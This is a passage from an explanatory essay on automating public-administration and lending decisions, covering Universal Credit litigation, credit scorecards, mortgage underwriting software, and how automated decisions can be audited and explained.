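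Another law gave DKK 1,000 to people on public benefits during the Covid-19 pandemic. It defined the recipients as people who had received one of the listed benefits in April 2020. Software could check this in the registers and pay an estimated 2.2 million people, without anyone having to assess individual applications. People whom the registers missed could still apply, so the agency kept a small manual process for errors in the data.

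In both cases the state gained speed and gave up little of the judgment that officials were good at. In a third example, from the agency's guidance, it more clearly gave something up. When the Danish state owes money to someone who owes it money, it can keep the payment and reduce the debt. A bill from 2015 let the authority do this without first consulting the debtor or examining the debtor's finances. The authority would deal with objections afterward. The tax authority had made almost 900,000 such deductions in 2012, and the tribunal had decided only 132 complaints, four of them at least partly in the debtor's favor. The low number suggests that few deductions were wrong, but it may also mean that people in debt seldom complain.

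### Do closed rules fit varied lives?

One argument for codification is that it treats people equally. Two students with the same income now receive the same grant, whether or not they can sew. In *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, Gøtze (2024) accepts that digital-ready laws can make decisions faster and more uniform. But he objects that they sort people into a few simple categories while people's circumstances are becoming more varied. Two people can match on every fact in the register and still differ in a way that an official would have thought important.

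He also argues that the drafting process is biased toward closed rules. The notes to a bill do not have to record that Parliament considered and rejected a discretionary rule, so a closed rule can look like the only option. Closed rules are also slower to correct. Officials who apply an open standard can adjust their practice as they see how it works, but if a fixed threshold turns out to be wrong, the legislature may have to pass an amendment.

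Gøtze makes a legal argument and does not measure how many people the new rules serve badly. His main case study also only partly fits the objection. In 2023 Denmark began sending homeowners preliminary property valuations produced by a digital system, and a vast number were plainly wrong. Owners could not complain until they received a final valuation, even though the preliminary one could already affect their taxes. But a house's value is an estimate, and these errors don't show that a fixed rule had replaced useful discretion. The case is better evidence for his other concern, that lawmakers reduce people's procedural rights to make a mass system workable.

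Gøtze reports that dismantling EFI, a failed Danish system for collecting public debts, would cost an estimated DKK 1.5 billion, and that such failures added momentum to the 2018 agreement. The agreement's supporters blamed the failures partly on laws drafted without considering the software that would have to apply them.

One compromise is to codify the ordinary case and let people ask for an exception. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which let someone point out circumstances the algorithm does not cover or a result that is clearly unjust. A similar German rule, in force since 2017, requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts a person reports if the automated process would not have picked them up. These provisions help only people who know that something has gone wrong and can explain it, and every case they bring takes up staff time that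 automation was meant to save.

### Universal Credit and the cost of changing the code

Once an agency has built software around a rule, changing the rule means changing the software. This became an argument in court in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a case about Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with low incomes. A computer calculates each award for an "assessment period" of one month, which starts on the date of the person's first claim. It counts the wages actually received in that period, as reported by employers through the tax authority. (Australia's Robodebt scheme had the opposite fault of spreading income evenly over periods in which people had not earned it.)

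For a parent with a job, the award is

$$A = M - 0.63 \times \max(0,\ E - W)$$

Here $M$ is the maximum award, $E$ is the wages received in the period, and $W$ is the work allowance, the amount a parent can earn before the benefit starts to fall.

The problem arose when payday fell close to the end of the period. In 2018, 31 March was a Saturday, so employers who usually paid on the last day of the month paid on Thursday 29 March instead. For someone whose period ran from 28 February to 30 March, the software counted two monthly wages in that period and none in the next.

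Danielle Johnson, who worked in a school canteen, earned £472 a month. Her maximum award was about £950, and the work allowance was £192. The formula gives her about £774 in a month with one wage payment, £476 in a month with two, and £950 in a month with none. Two months with one payment each would bring in £1,547 in benefit, but a month with two payments followed by a month with none brings in £1,426. She loses £121, which is 63 percent of the allowance she could not use in the month without wages.

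Someone with her dates would have had four such empty periods in 2018, at a total cost of £484. Johnson put her own loss at about £500 a year. (Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, gives £1,168 for four empty periods at 2020 rates, but that is the sum of the unused allowances. The benefit lost would be 63 percent of it, or about £736.)

The monthly swings did further damage. The four women who brought the case described rent arrears, overdrafts and visits to food banks. One turned down a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one period would have left her with no award.

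A lower court had tried to solve the problem by reading the regulation flexibly. Under the regulation, the calculation is "to be based on" the amounts received, and the judges thought this left room to move a wage into the month it belonged to. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because it held that the scheme was meant to let a computer calculate awards without an officer's evaluation, and that the flexible reading would require such evaluations in a great many cases.

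The judges then asked whether the government could reasonably refuse to add an exception. Its witnesses said the system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018 and would need about £1 billion more. One said software able to change the assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the lowest cost of rebuilding the calculator at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. Correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half, and the correction would last only as long as the claimant kept the same job and payday.

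The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. At the lowest estimate, a rebuild would have cost about £86 per claimant, less than Johnson lost from a single empty period. At £300 million, it would have cost about £3,500 each, more than seven years of her losses. Correcting every case once by hand would have taken 127,500 hours, roughly a year's work for 80 people. The department would have had to pay for any of these solutions, whereas the fault cost claimants money and reduced the department's spending on benefits.

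The court did not accept that the software was that hard to change. Weekends and bank holidays are known years in advance, and a program could recognize two similar payments close to the end of a period and move one. The government had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The court also found that officials had told the minister in 2012 that the system might be programmed to flag large changes in earnings, a feature the final design left out. It concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to fix the problem.

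Claimants rarely win on this ground. Meers describes another case from 2020, in which the High Court did not find a housing costs formula irrational even though it failed to reflect the full rent that tenants owed over a year.

In October 2020 the government introduced regulations that let it move a wage payment to a different assessment period, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. When an opposition member asked about compensation for past losses, the reply in StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020) was that the remedy would apply to future cases. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), however, a judge set aside four of one claimant's awards from 2020, two of which predated the Court of Appeal's ruling, and told the government to decide them again. The Court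 of Appeal had thought the software could be made to spot these cases, but *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a remedy that applies only where someone reports the problem.

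## Replacing judgment with a score: loans and mortgages

An agency can turn a decision into rules only if someone can state the rules. This was difficult in lending, because experienced loan officers often could not explain how they recognized a bad risk. Lenders eventually used their records of past loans instead of the officers' reasoning. A lender mainly wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and its records show which past borrowers did. A statistician can compare the facts on past applications with how the loans turned out, and use the pattern to compute a score that predicts the outcome for a new applicant. The lender then approves or refuses the loan by comparing the score with a cutoff.

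### How a scorecard works

The simplest scorecard is a table of points that a clerk can add up. To build one, a lender needs a sample of past loans that includes many defaults. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) mentions a traditional rule of thumb of at least 1,500. In an invented example, a finance company has files on 30,000 loans that borrowers repaid and 1,500 on which they defaulted, so the odds of repayment are 20 to 1.

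The developers take from each file the facts known when the person applied and the state of the loan some time later. They must also decide what counts as a default. Poon (2007) notes in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* that one lender might count a single missed payment and another only three months without payment. The same files can therefore produce different scorecards.

The developers then count the outcomes for each answer on the application form.

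| Characteristic | Answer | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repayment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | Under 2 | 6,000 | 600 | 10 to 1 | 10 |
| | 2 to 8 | 12,000 | 600 | 20 to 1 | 30 |
| | Over 8 | 12,000 | 300 | 40 to 1 | 50 |
| Bank accounts | None | 3,000 | 600 | 5 to 1 | 10 |
| | Checking or savings | 15,000 | 750 | 20 to 1 | 50 |
| | Both | 12,000 | 150 | 80 to 1 | 90 |
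| Late payments in the past year | None | 20,000 | 500 | 40 to 1 | 40 |
| | One or more | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 0 |

On this card, each doubling of the odds is worth 20 points. An answer with odds of repayment $o$ earns

$$\text{points} = c + 20\log_2\left(\frac{o}{20}\right)$$

The constant $c$ is 30 for years in the job, 50 for bank accounts and 20 for late payments. These constants get rid of negative numbers and give a total of 100 to an applicant with average odds. An applicant with a total score of $S$ has odds of repayment of

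$$20 \times 2^{(S-100)/20}$$

A score of 120 therefore means odds of 40 to 1, and a score of 80 means 10 to 1. The logarithm lets a clerk add points instead of multiplying odds.

The arithmetic assumes that the three characteristics are unrelated among borrowers who repaid, and also among those who defaulted, but real characteristics often overlap. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, points out that younger borrowers are less likely to own a home or to have been in their jobs for long. Counting each characteristic in full would penalize young borrowers several times for their age. Developers therefore estimate all the points together, and a typical card ends up with 8 to 12 characteristics.

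Suppose an applicant has been in her job for one year, has both kinds of bank account and made one late payment last year. She scores 10 + 90 + 0 = 100, which means odds of 20 to 1, or about a 4.8 percent chance of default.

Whether she gets the loan depends on the cutoff. If the company earns $60 on a loan that is repaid and loses $1,200 on a default, it breaks even at odds of 20 to 1, which is a score of 100. The company could approve everyone with 120 or more, refuse everyone with 80 or less, and refer those in between, including her, to a loan officer. With three years in her job, she would have scored 120, and the software would have approved the loan without anyone looking at it.

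If 31,500 new applicants resembled the old borrowers, the software would approve 19,460 of them, refuse 6,160 and refer 5,880. It would decide 81 percent of the cases, and a wider referral band would reduce that share. Only 1.3 percent of the approved applicants would default. But 5,200 of the people refused would have repaid, and the company would never know, because it did not lend to them. A lender's default rate therefore counts mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals.

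Scorecards also let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which the "knock-out" rules that many lenders used before did not. A lender might have required two years in the same job and a year without late payments. The woman fails both tests, so a lender using those rules would have refused her without considering her bank accounts.

The points need not match anyone's idea of a good borrower. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) reproduces a 1977 example card that gives 35 points to people who have been in their jobs for less than a year, but only 30 to those who have stayed between one and four and a half years. A loan officer probably wouldn't write such a rule. The developers could use the pattern without knowing its cause, but that makes a refusal harder to explain, and American lenders must by law give reasons.

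### Fair, Isaac and the spread of scoring

The 1977 card came from Fair, Isaac & Company, which William Fair and Earl Isaac had founded in California in 1956. Both men worked in operations research, the use of mathematics to improve how organizations run. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders, offering to predict which borrowers would default. Only a branch of American Investment, a St. Louis finance company, replied. In 1958 they made it the first commercial scorecards. By 1969 Fair, Isaac had made seven, each for a different region, together covering American Investment's 800 offices.

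Making a card took a lot of manual work. Lenders kept their records on paper, so Fair, Isaac's analysts drove between loan offices to photograph the files. Women working from home in California then coded the handwritten entries, at rates starting at seven cents a file. A computer analyzed the results, but the finished card was a piece of cardboard. According to Poon, the company kept the cards to about ten or twelve questions and used only addition, because the clerks had no calculating machines.

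When a clerk scored an applicant by hand, the decision was already close to a programmed one. The clerk looked up the applicant's answers on a scorecard, added the points, and applied a cutoff that the lender's managers had set. Putting the scorecard into software later did not require any more understanding of how loan officers think.

Fishelson-Holstine, who was a vice president at the company, reports that the first projects reduced late payment by up to 20 to 30 percent at a similar volume of lending, or let lenders make 20 to 30 percent more loans with the same level of late payment. These are the company's own figures for a product it sold. Few lenders found them persuasive at first, and scoring caught on only in the early 1970s, once bank credit cards were well established. By the end of that decade, 60 percent of the largest American banks and 70 percent of finance companies were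 using it for at least one type of credit.

Credit cards suited scoring because they involved huge numbers of small decisions. A custom scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop, but the Federal Reserve Board observes that applying one to a few million cases costs little more than applying it to a few hundred. In the earlier cost test, $F$ was high and $c_s$ very low. Some lenders also saved money by using the scorecard to settle clear cases before buying a credit report, which cost two or three dollars. A lender could recover the scorecard's cost by avoiding 11,000 to 16,000 reports.

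Scoring took over some existing decisions, and its low cost per case made additional ones worthwhile. The Federal Reserve Board concludes that lenders could not have offered very large numbers of small loans, each with a small expected return, without statistical methods. Many of these loans would not have been worth a loan officer's time.

At first, a lender needed records of its own past loans to build a scorecard. In the 1980s, developers began to build scorecards from the records of credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing histories from many lenders. In 1989 Fair, Isaac released the general-purpose score that became known as FICO. A new or small lender could now buy scores without any loan history of its own. Lenders could also score people who had never contacted them and mail credit card offers to those above the cutoff, so they made part of the decision before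 anyone applied. Germany's Schufa, whose scores led to the European court ruling, similarly sells predictions to lenders.

### Why large business loans stayed with people

In 2007 the Federal Reserve Board still considered human judgment the only practical way to evaluate multimillion-dollar loans to larger businesses. There are few such loans, and the terms and the borrower's circumstances tend to be unique and complex. For example, a bank might lend to a shipbuilder whose future depends on one contract and one lawsuit. The bank would not have enough similar past loans to estimate how likely the shipbuilder is to default.

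If a bank makes 200 large business loans a year and 2 percent of them fail, it sees four defaults a year and would need 375 years to collect the 1,500 that the rule of thumb calls for. Some developers manage with fewer, and banks could pool their records, but by the time they had enough cases, many would be too old to be a good guide to the present.

The bank also has little to gain by saving the officer's time on a large loan. If an officer spends $20,000 worth of time on a $50 million loan, the cost is 0.04 percent of the amount lent, and one avoided default would pay for many such reviews. Small-business loans are more numerous and more alike, so banks have more to gain by scoring them. Fair, Isaac reported in 1995 that scoring had cut the work on a small-business application from 8–12 hours to 30 minutes.

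Loan size matters less than this contrast might suggest. Software now assesses most American mortgages, even though a mortgage is usually the largest loan a household ever takes out. Lenders make millions of mortgages on fairly standard terms, and the house gives them some protection if the borrower defaults.

### Three ways to automate a mortgage decision

Mortgage lenders nevertheless adopted scoring late. Until the early 1990s, underwriters, the employees who assess the risk of a loan, checked each application against written guidelines. The most influential guidelines came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. One important limit was on the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's gross monthly income that goes to debt payments. The limit was normally about 36 percent, but an underwriter could allow more if the application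 was strong in other ways.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began using underwriting software called CLUES in February 1993. Its developers had studied how expert underwriters made decisions and written rules intended to give the same answers. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that CLUES was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches. Countrywide funded the loans CLUES approved, with no further review, and human underwriters took over the applications it did not approve.

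A refinancing boom had left Countrywide short of underwriters, so it wanted more loans per employee and was not trying to change its lending standards. But copying experts is useful only if the experts are right, and mortgage underwriters had little chance to learn from their mistakes because defaults are rare and may come years after the decision. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, call the attempt to copy underwriters a "dead end" and quote an industry professional who wrote that by 1995 people seriously questioned the accuracy of such systems.

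The early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, released in 1995, mostly automated the written guidelines that underwriters had been applying by hand. This made the process faster but left the standards largely unchanged. Fannie Mae later added statistical predictions of default, and by 1997 the developers' paper, *Desktop Underwriter*, described a system that combined statistics with rules of thumb.

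Freddie Mac used statistics from the beginning. Its Loan Prospector, which lenders began testing in 1994, applied rules based on how past mortgages had performed. For most ordinary mortgages it gave one of two results, "accept" or "caution". After an "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. After a "caution", an underwriter had to assess the application and could still find it acceptable. Like CLUES, Loan Prospector could approve a loan by itself, but only a person could refuse one.

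A paper worksheet that Freddie Mac produced for a program aimed at lower-income buyers shows how the statistical approach differed from the old limits. Lenders added up a loan's risk units, and it passed with 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues use the worksheet to score hypothetical applications. In one, the borrower's debt-to-income ratio is above 50.5 percent, which adds 30 units, but an excellent credit score subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14. Another borrower has a ratio below 32.6 percent, which adds nothing, but a mediocre credit score of 640 adds 17, so the loan fails. A fixed limit of 36 percent would have rejected the first loan and passed the second.

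The models gave income less weight because defaults often result from borrowers losing their income while owing more than the house is worth. A low debt-to-income ratio at the start is little protection against this, since someone who loses a job has no income to cover even a small payment. Down payment size and credit history turned out to be better predictors.

Freddie Mac had an unusual chance to compare the worksheet with human underwriters. It had bought about 1,000 loans under the same program and then found that their risk characteristics fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method rated about half the loans good enough to buy, but their ratings differed on many individual loans. Since the borrowers already had their money, Freddie Mac could see what happened to the loans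 each method would have rejected.

Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet had a foreclosure rate almost three times as high as those that passed. The underwriters' ratings predicted almost nothing, and the loans they accepted did about as well as the ones they rejected. These results come from a single batch of loans with known problems, and underwriters may have been better at judging ordinary applications.

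Researchers later ran two versions of Loan Prospector on the same loans. The 1995 version accepted 45 percent of them, and those loans became seriously delinquent at about a fifth of the average rate for the whole batch. The 2000 version accepted 87 percent, with serious delinquencies at 70 percent of the average rate. The underwriters had accepted 52 percent, with serious delinquencies slightly above the average rate. As Freddie Mac came to trust its model, it chose to accept more risk, which cut the share of this batch that would have gone to an underwriter from 55 percent to 13 percent.

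Lenders adopted the systems gradually. Loan Prospector cost about $400 per approved loan in late 1995, and one lender's representative said the company loved it but it was "still not cost-effective". Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac accepted the other's automated decisions, so a lender that wanted to sell to both had to pay for two systems. In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. Use rose sharply in 1998, when a refinancing boom would otherwise have forced lenders to hire many more underwriters, and reached just over 60 percent by 2001.

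### What the new rules did to lending and house prices

Because Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector arrived together but applied different rules, economists can separate the effect of automation from the effect of new standards. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, a study they revised in 2026, compare the first lenders to use each system. If $H$ is the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income, the basic comparison is

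$$\left(H^{LP}_{\text{after}} - H^{LP}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(H^{DU}_{\text{after}} - H^{DU}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $LP$ stands for Loan Prospector's first users and $DU$ for Desktop Underwriter's. Both groups gained from automation, so subtracting one group's change from the other's should leave the effect of Freddie Mac's statistical rules. The study covers 1992 to 1996 and stops there because Desktop Underwriter began to apply similar rules around 1997.

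Lenders mostly chose the system of the company that already bought their loans. This makes it less likely that lenders skewed the comparison by choosing Loan Prospector because they already expected to take more risks. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also compare loans in the same ZIP code, income group and year, so a local housing boom is unlikely to explain the difference.

The statistical rules increased the share of these large loans by about 2 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the 22 percent average. Borrowers at all income levels took out larger loans relative to their income. There was almost no effect on loans for which Freddie Mac's rules could not have loosened lending standards, such as those that lenders sold to Fannie Mae. This makes it more likely that the rules caused the increase.

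House prices also rose more in ZIP codes that were more exposed to the new rules, meaning those where Loan Prospector's first users had a larger share of the mortgages. An additional 4.4 percentage points of market share (one standard deviation) raised prices by about 1.8 percent over three years. Prices in the more exposed places had not been rising faster before the new rules. When the economists repeated the analysis with similar lenders that had not adopted either system early, they found no significant effect.

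Early users of Loan Prospector saved a modest amount of time. They took about four days less than comparable lenders to go from application to closing, and about 11 days less to refuse an application. Lenders had bought the software mainly to work faster, but it had a larger effect on how much people could borrow, which suggests that a lender that replaces judgment with a score may also be changing its policy.

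In 2023, lenders used the two companies' systems to underwrite about two-thirds of new American mortgages, so a change to either system can affect borrowers at thousands of lenders at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that house prices in different counties moved more closely together when the counties' lenders used the same system, though the typical effect was small.

The spread of these systems may have helped cause the housing boom of the 2000s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that it could account for a 16 percent rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. In an American Banker opinion piece, *Mortgage Industry's Need for Speed Played Big Role in Crisis*, a former Freddie Mac employee traces the roots of the later mortgage crisis to Loan Prospector.

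Foote and colleagues disagree about the boom, although they accept that the software loosened income limits in the 1990s. They expect looser limits to help mainly people whose current income is low compared with what they will earn later. Homeownership did rise especially fast after 1994 among young people who had been to college. But in the 2000s, the average new mortgage grew at about the same rate for rich and poor borrowers. They take this as a sign that people at all income levels expected house prices to keep rising, and that lenders relaxed their standards in response.

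The disagreement is partly about how looser standards would appear in the data. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that Loan Prospector increased borrowing across the income range, so a broad rise in borrowing does not rule out a change in lending rules. They also object that the other side assumes lenders adopted the software immediately, when its use was still growing in the late 1990s.

Their evidence for a local effect in the mid-1990s is strong. The national figure is much less certain, because they assume that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones and that local price rises can be added up across the country. If the supply of money for mortgages had been fixed, for instance, more borrowing would have raised interest rates and held prices down. The study's main evidence also ends in 1996, well before the years Foote and colleagues are trying to explain. The software may well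 have contributed to the early boom while expectations drove most of what followed.

### Human underwriters against software

Studies of mortgages in the 1990s compare lenders that chose different systems. Assigning similar applications to people or software at random is a more direct test. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) reports such an experiment with 140,000 applications at an auto lender. The loans that software underwrote earned 10.2 percent more profit than those people underwrote, and defaulted 6.8 percent less often.

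Those loans also carried higher interest rates, so part of the extra profit probably came from charging borrowers more. The lower default rate is better evidence that the software assessed risk more accurately, since higher payments would normally make default more likely. The reduction is relative, so if 10 percent of the loans that people approved had defaulted, about 9.3 percent of the software's would have.

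According to the published version, *Rise of the Machines* (2024), people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the software's results stayed fairly stable while the people's became much worse. The gap was also wider near approval thresholds where someone involved in the loan might gain from a decision that was bad for the lender, so some of the software's advantage may have come from removing a conflict of interest.

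Other research tends to favor automated underwriting. In the introduction to a paper on auto loans, Khoei cites studies in which automated underwriting sped up lending without increasing defaults, reduced discrimination, and gave high-risk borrowers more access to credit. Auto lending suits software because a lender has many past cases and eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Even an auto loan considered complex has thousands of precedents, unlike the loan to the shipbuilder.

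The experiment suggests that in auto lending, people may be worst at judging the applications in the referral band, which are the ones the software cannot settle. Lenders usually send these to loan officers on the assumption that hard cases need human judgment. Referring them makes most sense when the officer can learn something the software does not have, for example by calling the woman with the score of 100 and finding out that her one late payment was the bank's mistake.

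## Auditability: whether a decision can be checked afterwards

When software refuses an applicant over a late payment that was her bank's mistake, nobody phones her before the decision, so someone has to find the error afterwards.

There are three ways to check lending decisions afterwards. An auditor can run the same facts through the rule again to see whether it produces the same decision. An applicant who was refused can obtain the reasons. Or the lender can measure outcomes over many cases, for instance by counting how many approved borrowers default.

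Each method misses some errors. A replay would produce the same refusal for this applicant, because the mistake is in the facts. A statement of reasons would let her find the mistake, but the lender's default rate would not reveal it. If the whole scorecard were out of date, the reasons sent to each applicant would still look normal, and only the default rate would show the problem.

### Replaying the rule: invoices and internal controls

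When a supplier's invoice arrives, many companies let software pay it if it agrees with two other records, the order and the delivery record. Accountants call this three-way matching. Suppose the invoice bills for $q_i$ units at a price of $p_i$ each, the company received $q_d$ units, and the price on the order was $p_o$. With a price tolerance of $t$, the software pays if

$$q_i \le q_d \quad \text{and} \quad p_i \le (1+t)\,p_o$$

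In a hypothetical example, a company orders 500 boxes at $12 each and allows a tolerance of 2 percent. All 500 arrive, and the supplier bills $12.15 per box. The price is 1.25 percent too high, which is within the tolerance, so the software pays the full $6,075. Querying the $75 difference could cost more than it recovers. If only 480 boxes had arrived, the software would have held the invoice for a clerk.

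A year later, an auditor can apply the formula to the same three records and get the same answer without relying on anyone's memory. This works only if the company has kept the records unaltered, along with the tolerance in force when the decision was made. If a clerk raised the price on the order after the invoice came in, an auditor repeating the check would approve an overpayment.

American law rewards companies for keeping such records. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The section doesn't require software, but the auditing rules make an automated control cheaper to check. Under *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), from the Public Company Accounting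 Oversight Board, an auditor who has tested a program can rely on that test in later years, as long as the program hasn't changed and the company still controls who can change it. The auditor has to test clerks' work again each year, because someone who was careful last year may be careless this year. If 20 offices approve invoices by hand and the auditor samples 40 approvals at each, the auditor checks 800 files a year. One program serving all 20 offices might need only a single test and a look at the log of changes.

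A replay shows only that the software followed the rule. A supplier who learns about the 2 percent tolerance can overcharge by 1.9 percent on every order, which comes to $190,000 a year on annual purchases of $10 million. Every invoice would pass a replay, and someone would have to compare prices across many invoices to notice the pattern.

### Reasons for one refusal

American credit law requires lenders to justify individual refusals, and it gives them an incentive to justify their scoring systems too. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids discrimination in lending. According to BankersOnline, a trade publication, the regulation's drafters defined credit scoring mainly to govern how a lender may use an applicant's age.

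*Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014) lists four conditions a system must meet to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." It must be based on a rigorous statistical analysis of fairly recent applicants, serve a legitimate business purpose such as limiting defaults, and follow accepted statistical practice. The lender must also use its own data to retest the system periodically, and adjust it if necessary.

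Under the law, a lender whose tested scoring system qualifies may give points for age, provided that people aged 62 or older get at least as many as younger applicants. A loan officer, or a scoring system that doesn't qualify, can consider age only in much narrower ways.

The duty to give reasons applies whether a person or software makes the decision. The lender must state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, does not require any particular number of reasons.

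Even on a simple scorecard, it can be unclear which reasons are the principal ones. Suppose a man applies to the finance company whose invented scorecard was described earlier. He has been in his job for a year, has one bank account and made a late payment last year. He scores 60, and the software refuses him.

| Characteristic | His points | Average of all applicants | Points below average | Points below maximum |
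|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 10 | 34 | 24 | 40 |
| Bank accounts | 50 | 61 | 11 | 40 |
| Late payments | 0 | 26 | 26 | 40 |

Compared with the average applicant, he lost the most points for the late payment and nearly as many for his short time in the job. Compared with a perfect applicant, he lost the same number on all three. The CFPB's official commentary accepts the comparison with the average, among other methods. In a model where the effect of one fact depends on the others, there are no separate points to compare, so the lender has to estimate how much each fact contributed.

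European law now points toward a different kind of explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data-protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, but another court then had to decide what the firm should tell her.

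According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the firm has to describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested telling her how much different data would have changed the result.

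For the man with 60 points, such an explanation might be that without the late payment he would have scored 100, and a loan officer would have considered his application. The lender produces this explanation by rerunning the rule with one fact changed. The man can then dispute the late payment if it was recorded in error.

If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or the data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

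German law has moved in a similar direction. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that a leading commentary now regards the 1976 exception that let authorities omit reasons as dead law, and that lawyers value reasons because they make automated decisions less opaque. Some lawyers also read the ban on automating discretionary decisions as a way to limit automation to cases that a court can fully review.

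### Measuring outcomes: the rules for bank models

Banks use many models whose workings are hard to explain, so their regulators put much of the emphasis on results. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) replaced the American guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition covers credit scores but not invoice matching, because the guidance excludes software that simply follows fixed rules.

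The guidance describes how a bank should validate a model, normally before using it. Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and influential enough to get changes made, examine the model's design, assumptions and data. If they can't usefully examine the theory, they may compare the model's results with those of other models. The bank then compares the model's predictions with what actually happens, a step called outcomes analysis, and keeps doing so for as long as it uses the model.

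On the invented scorecard, a score of 120 means odds of repayment of 40 to 1. If the company lends to 10,000 people with that score, it should expect about 244 defaults. Suppose it sees 400. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, and the true odds at this score are now closer to 24 to 1. If the odds have fallen by the same proportion at every score, the company would have to raise its cutoff by

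$$20\log_2\left(\frac{40}{24}\right) \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

to get back to the level of risk it intended to take. It can make this correction without knowing why borrowers have changed.

The same approach covers models a bank buys from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code, data or method secret. The bank is still supposed to learn what it can about the design and check whether the predictions are accurate. The guidance isn't binding. A bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

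Outcomes analysis finds only the errors that somebody decides to count. A model can predict defaults accurately and still refuse far more women than men. Under the "effects test" in Regulation B, a neutral policy with such an effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that a less unequal policy could not meet as well. Skanderson and Ritter note that lawyers disagreed about whether the underlying act allowed such claims at all. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a new rule removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule severely weakens the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. Lenders must still give reasons to each person they refuse, but a woman can't tell from her letter whether the scorecard treats women as a group worse than men.

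### How distrust can lead to delegation

Auditability makes delegation easier, and demands for it may also cause delegation. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt numerical rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust their judgment, because quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." An official with a secure position can defend a decision by appealing to experience, but one whom legislators, rivals or the courts can easily attack needs a method that others can check and that seems to leave no room for favoritism.

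Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defenses. A 1936 law required the benefits of federal flood-control work to exceed its costs. Railroads, power companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's estimates, and over the following decades it adopted stricter and more uniform methods. French state engineers also used economic calculations, but they belonged to a respected elite and had more freedom to use their own judgment. Porter concludes that the strict rules came from the Corps's political weakness, since the engineers in both countries were capable of the same mathematics.

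Porter was writing about rules that people applied, but once an agency has replaced judgment with a calculation to satisfy its critics, it has done most of the work needed to hand the decision to software.

Lending offers some support for his argument. The Federal Reserve Board observes that loan officers with different experience consider different factors and weigh them differently, whereas a scoring system treats the same information the same way every time. A lender accused of discrimination can therefore defend a score more easily than an officer's impression. Scoring also spread quickly in the 1970s, when the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was passed, but the growth of bank credit cards in those years would have favored scoring whatever the law said.

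Distrust can also hinder delegation, as it has in Germany, where the public does not trust the state with personal data. Porter's argument seems to hold where people distrust officials more than they distrust the method that would replace them.

### Delegation without open reasons

Banks used neural networks to detect card fraud in the 1990s without understanding every decision the networks made. A neural network combines many facts about a purchase through layers of weighted sums, using weights learned from past examples. No single weight corresponds to a reason an employee could give a customer.

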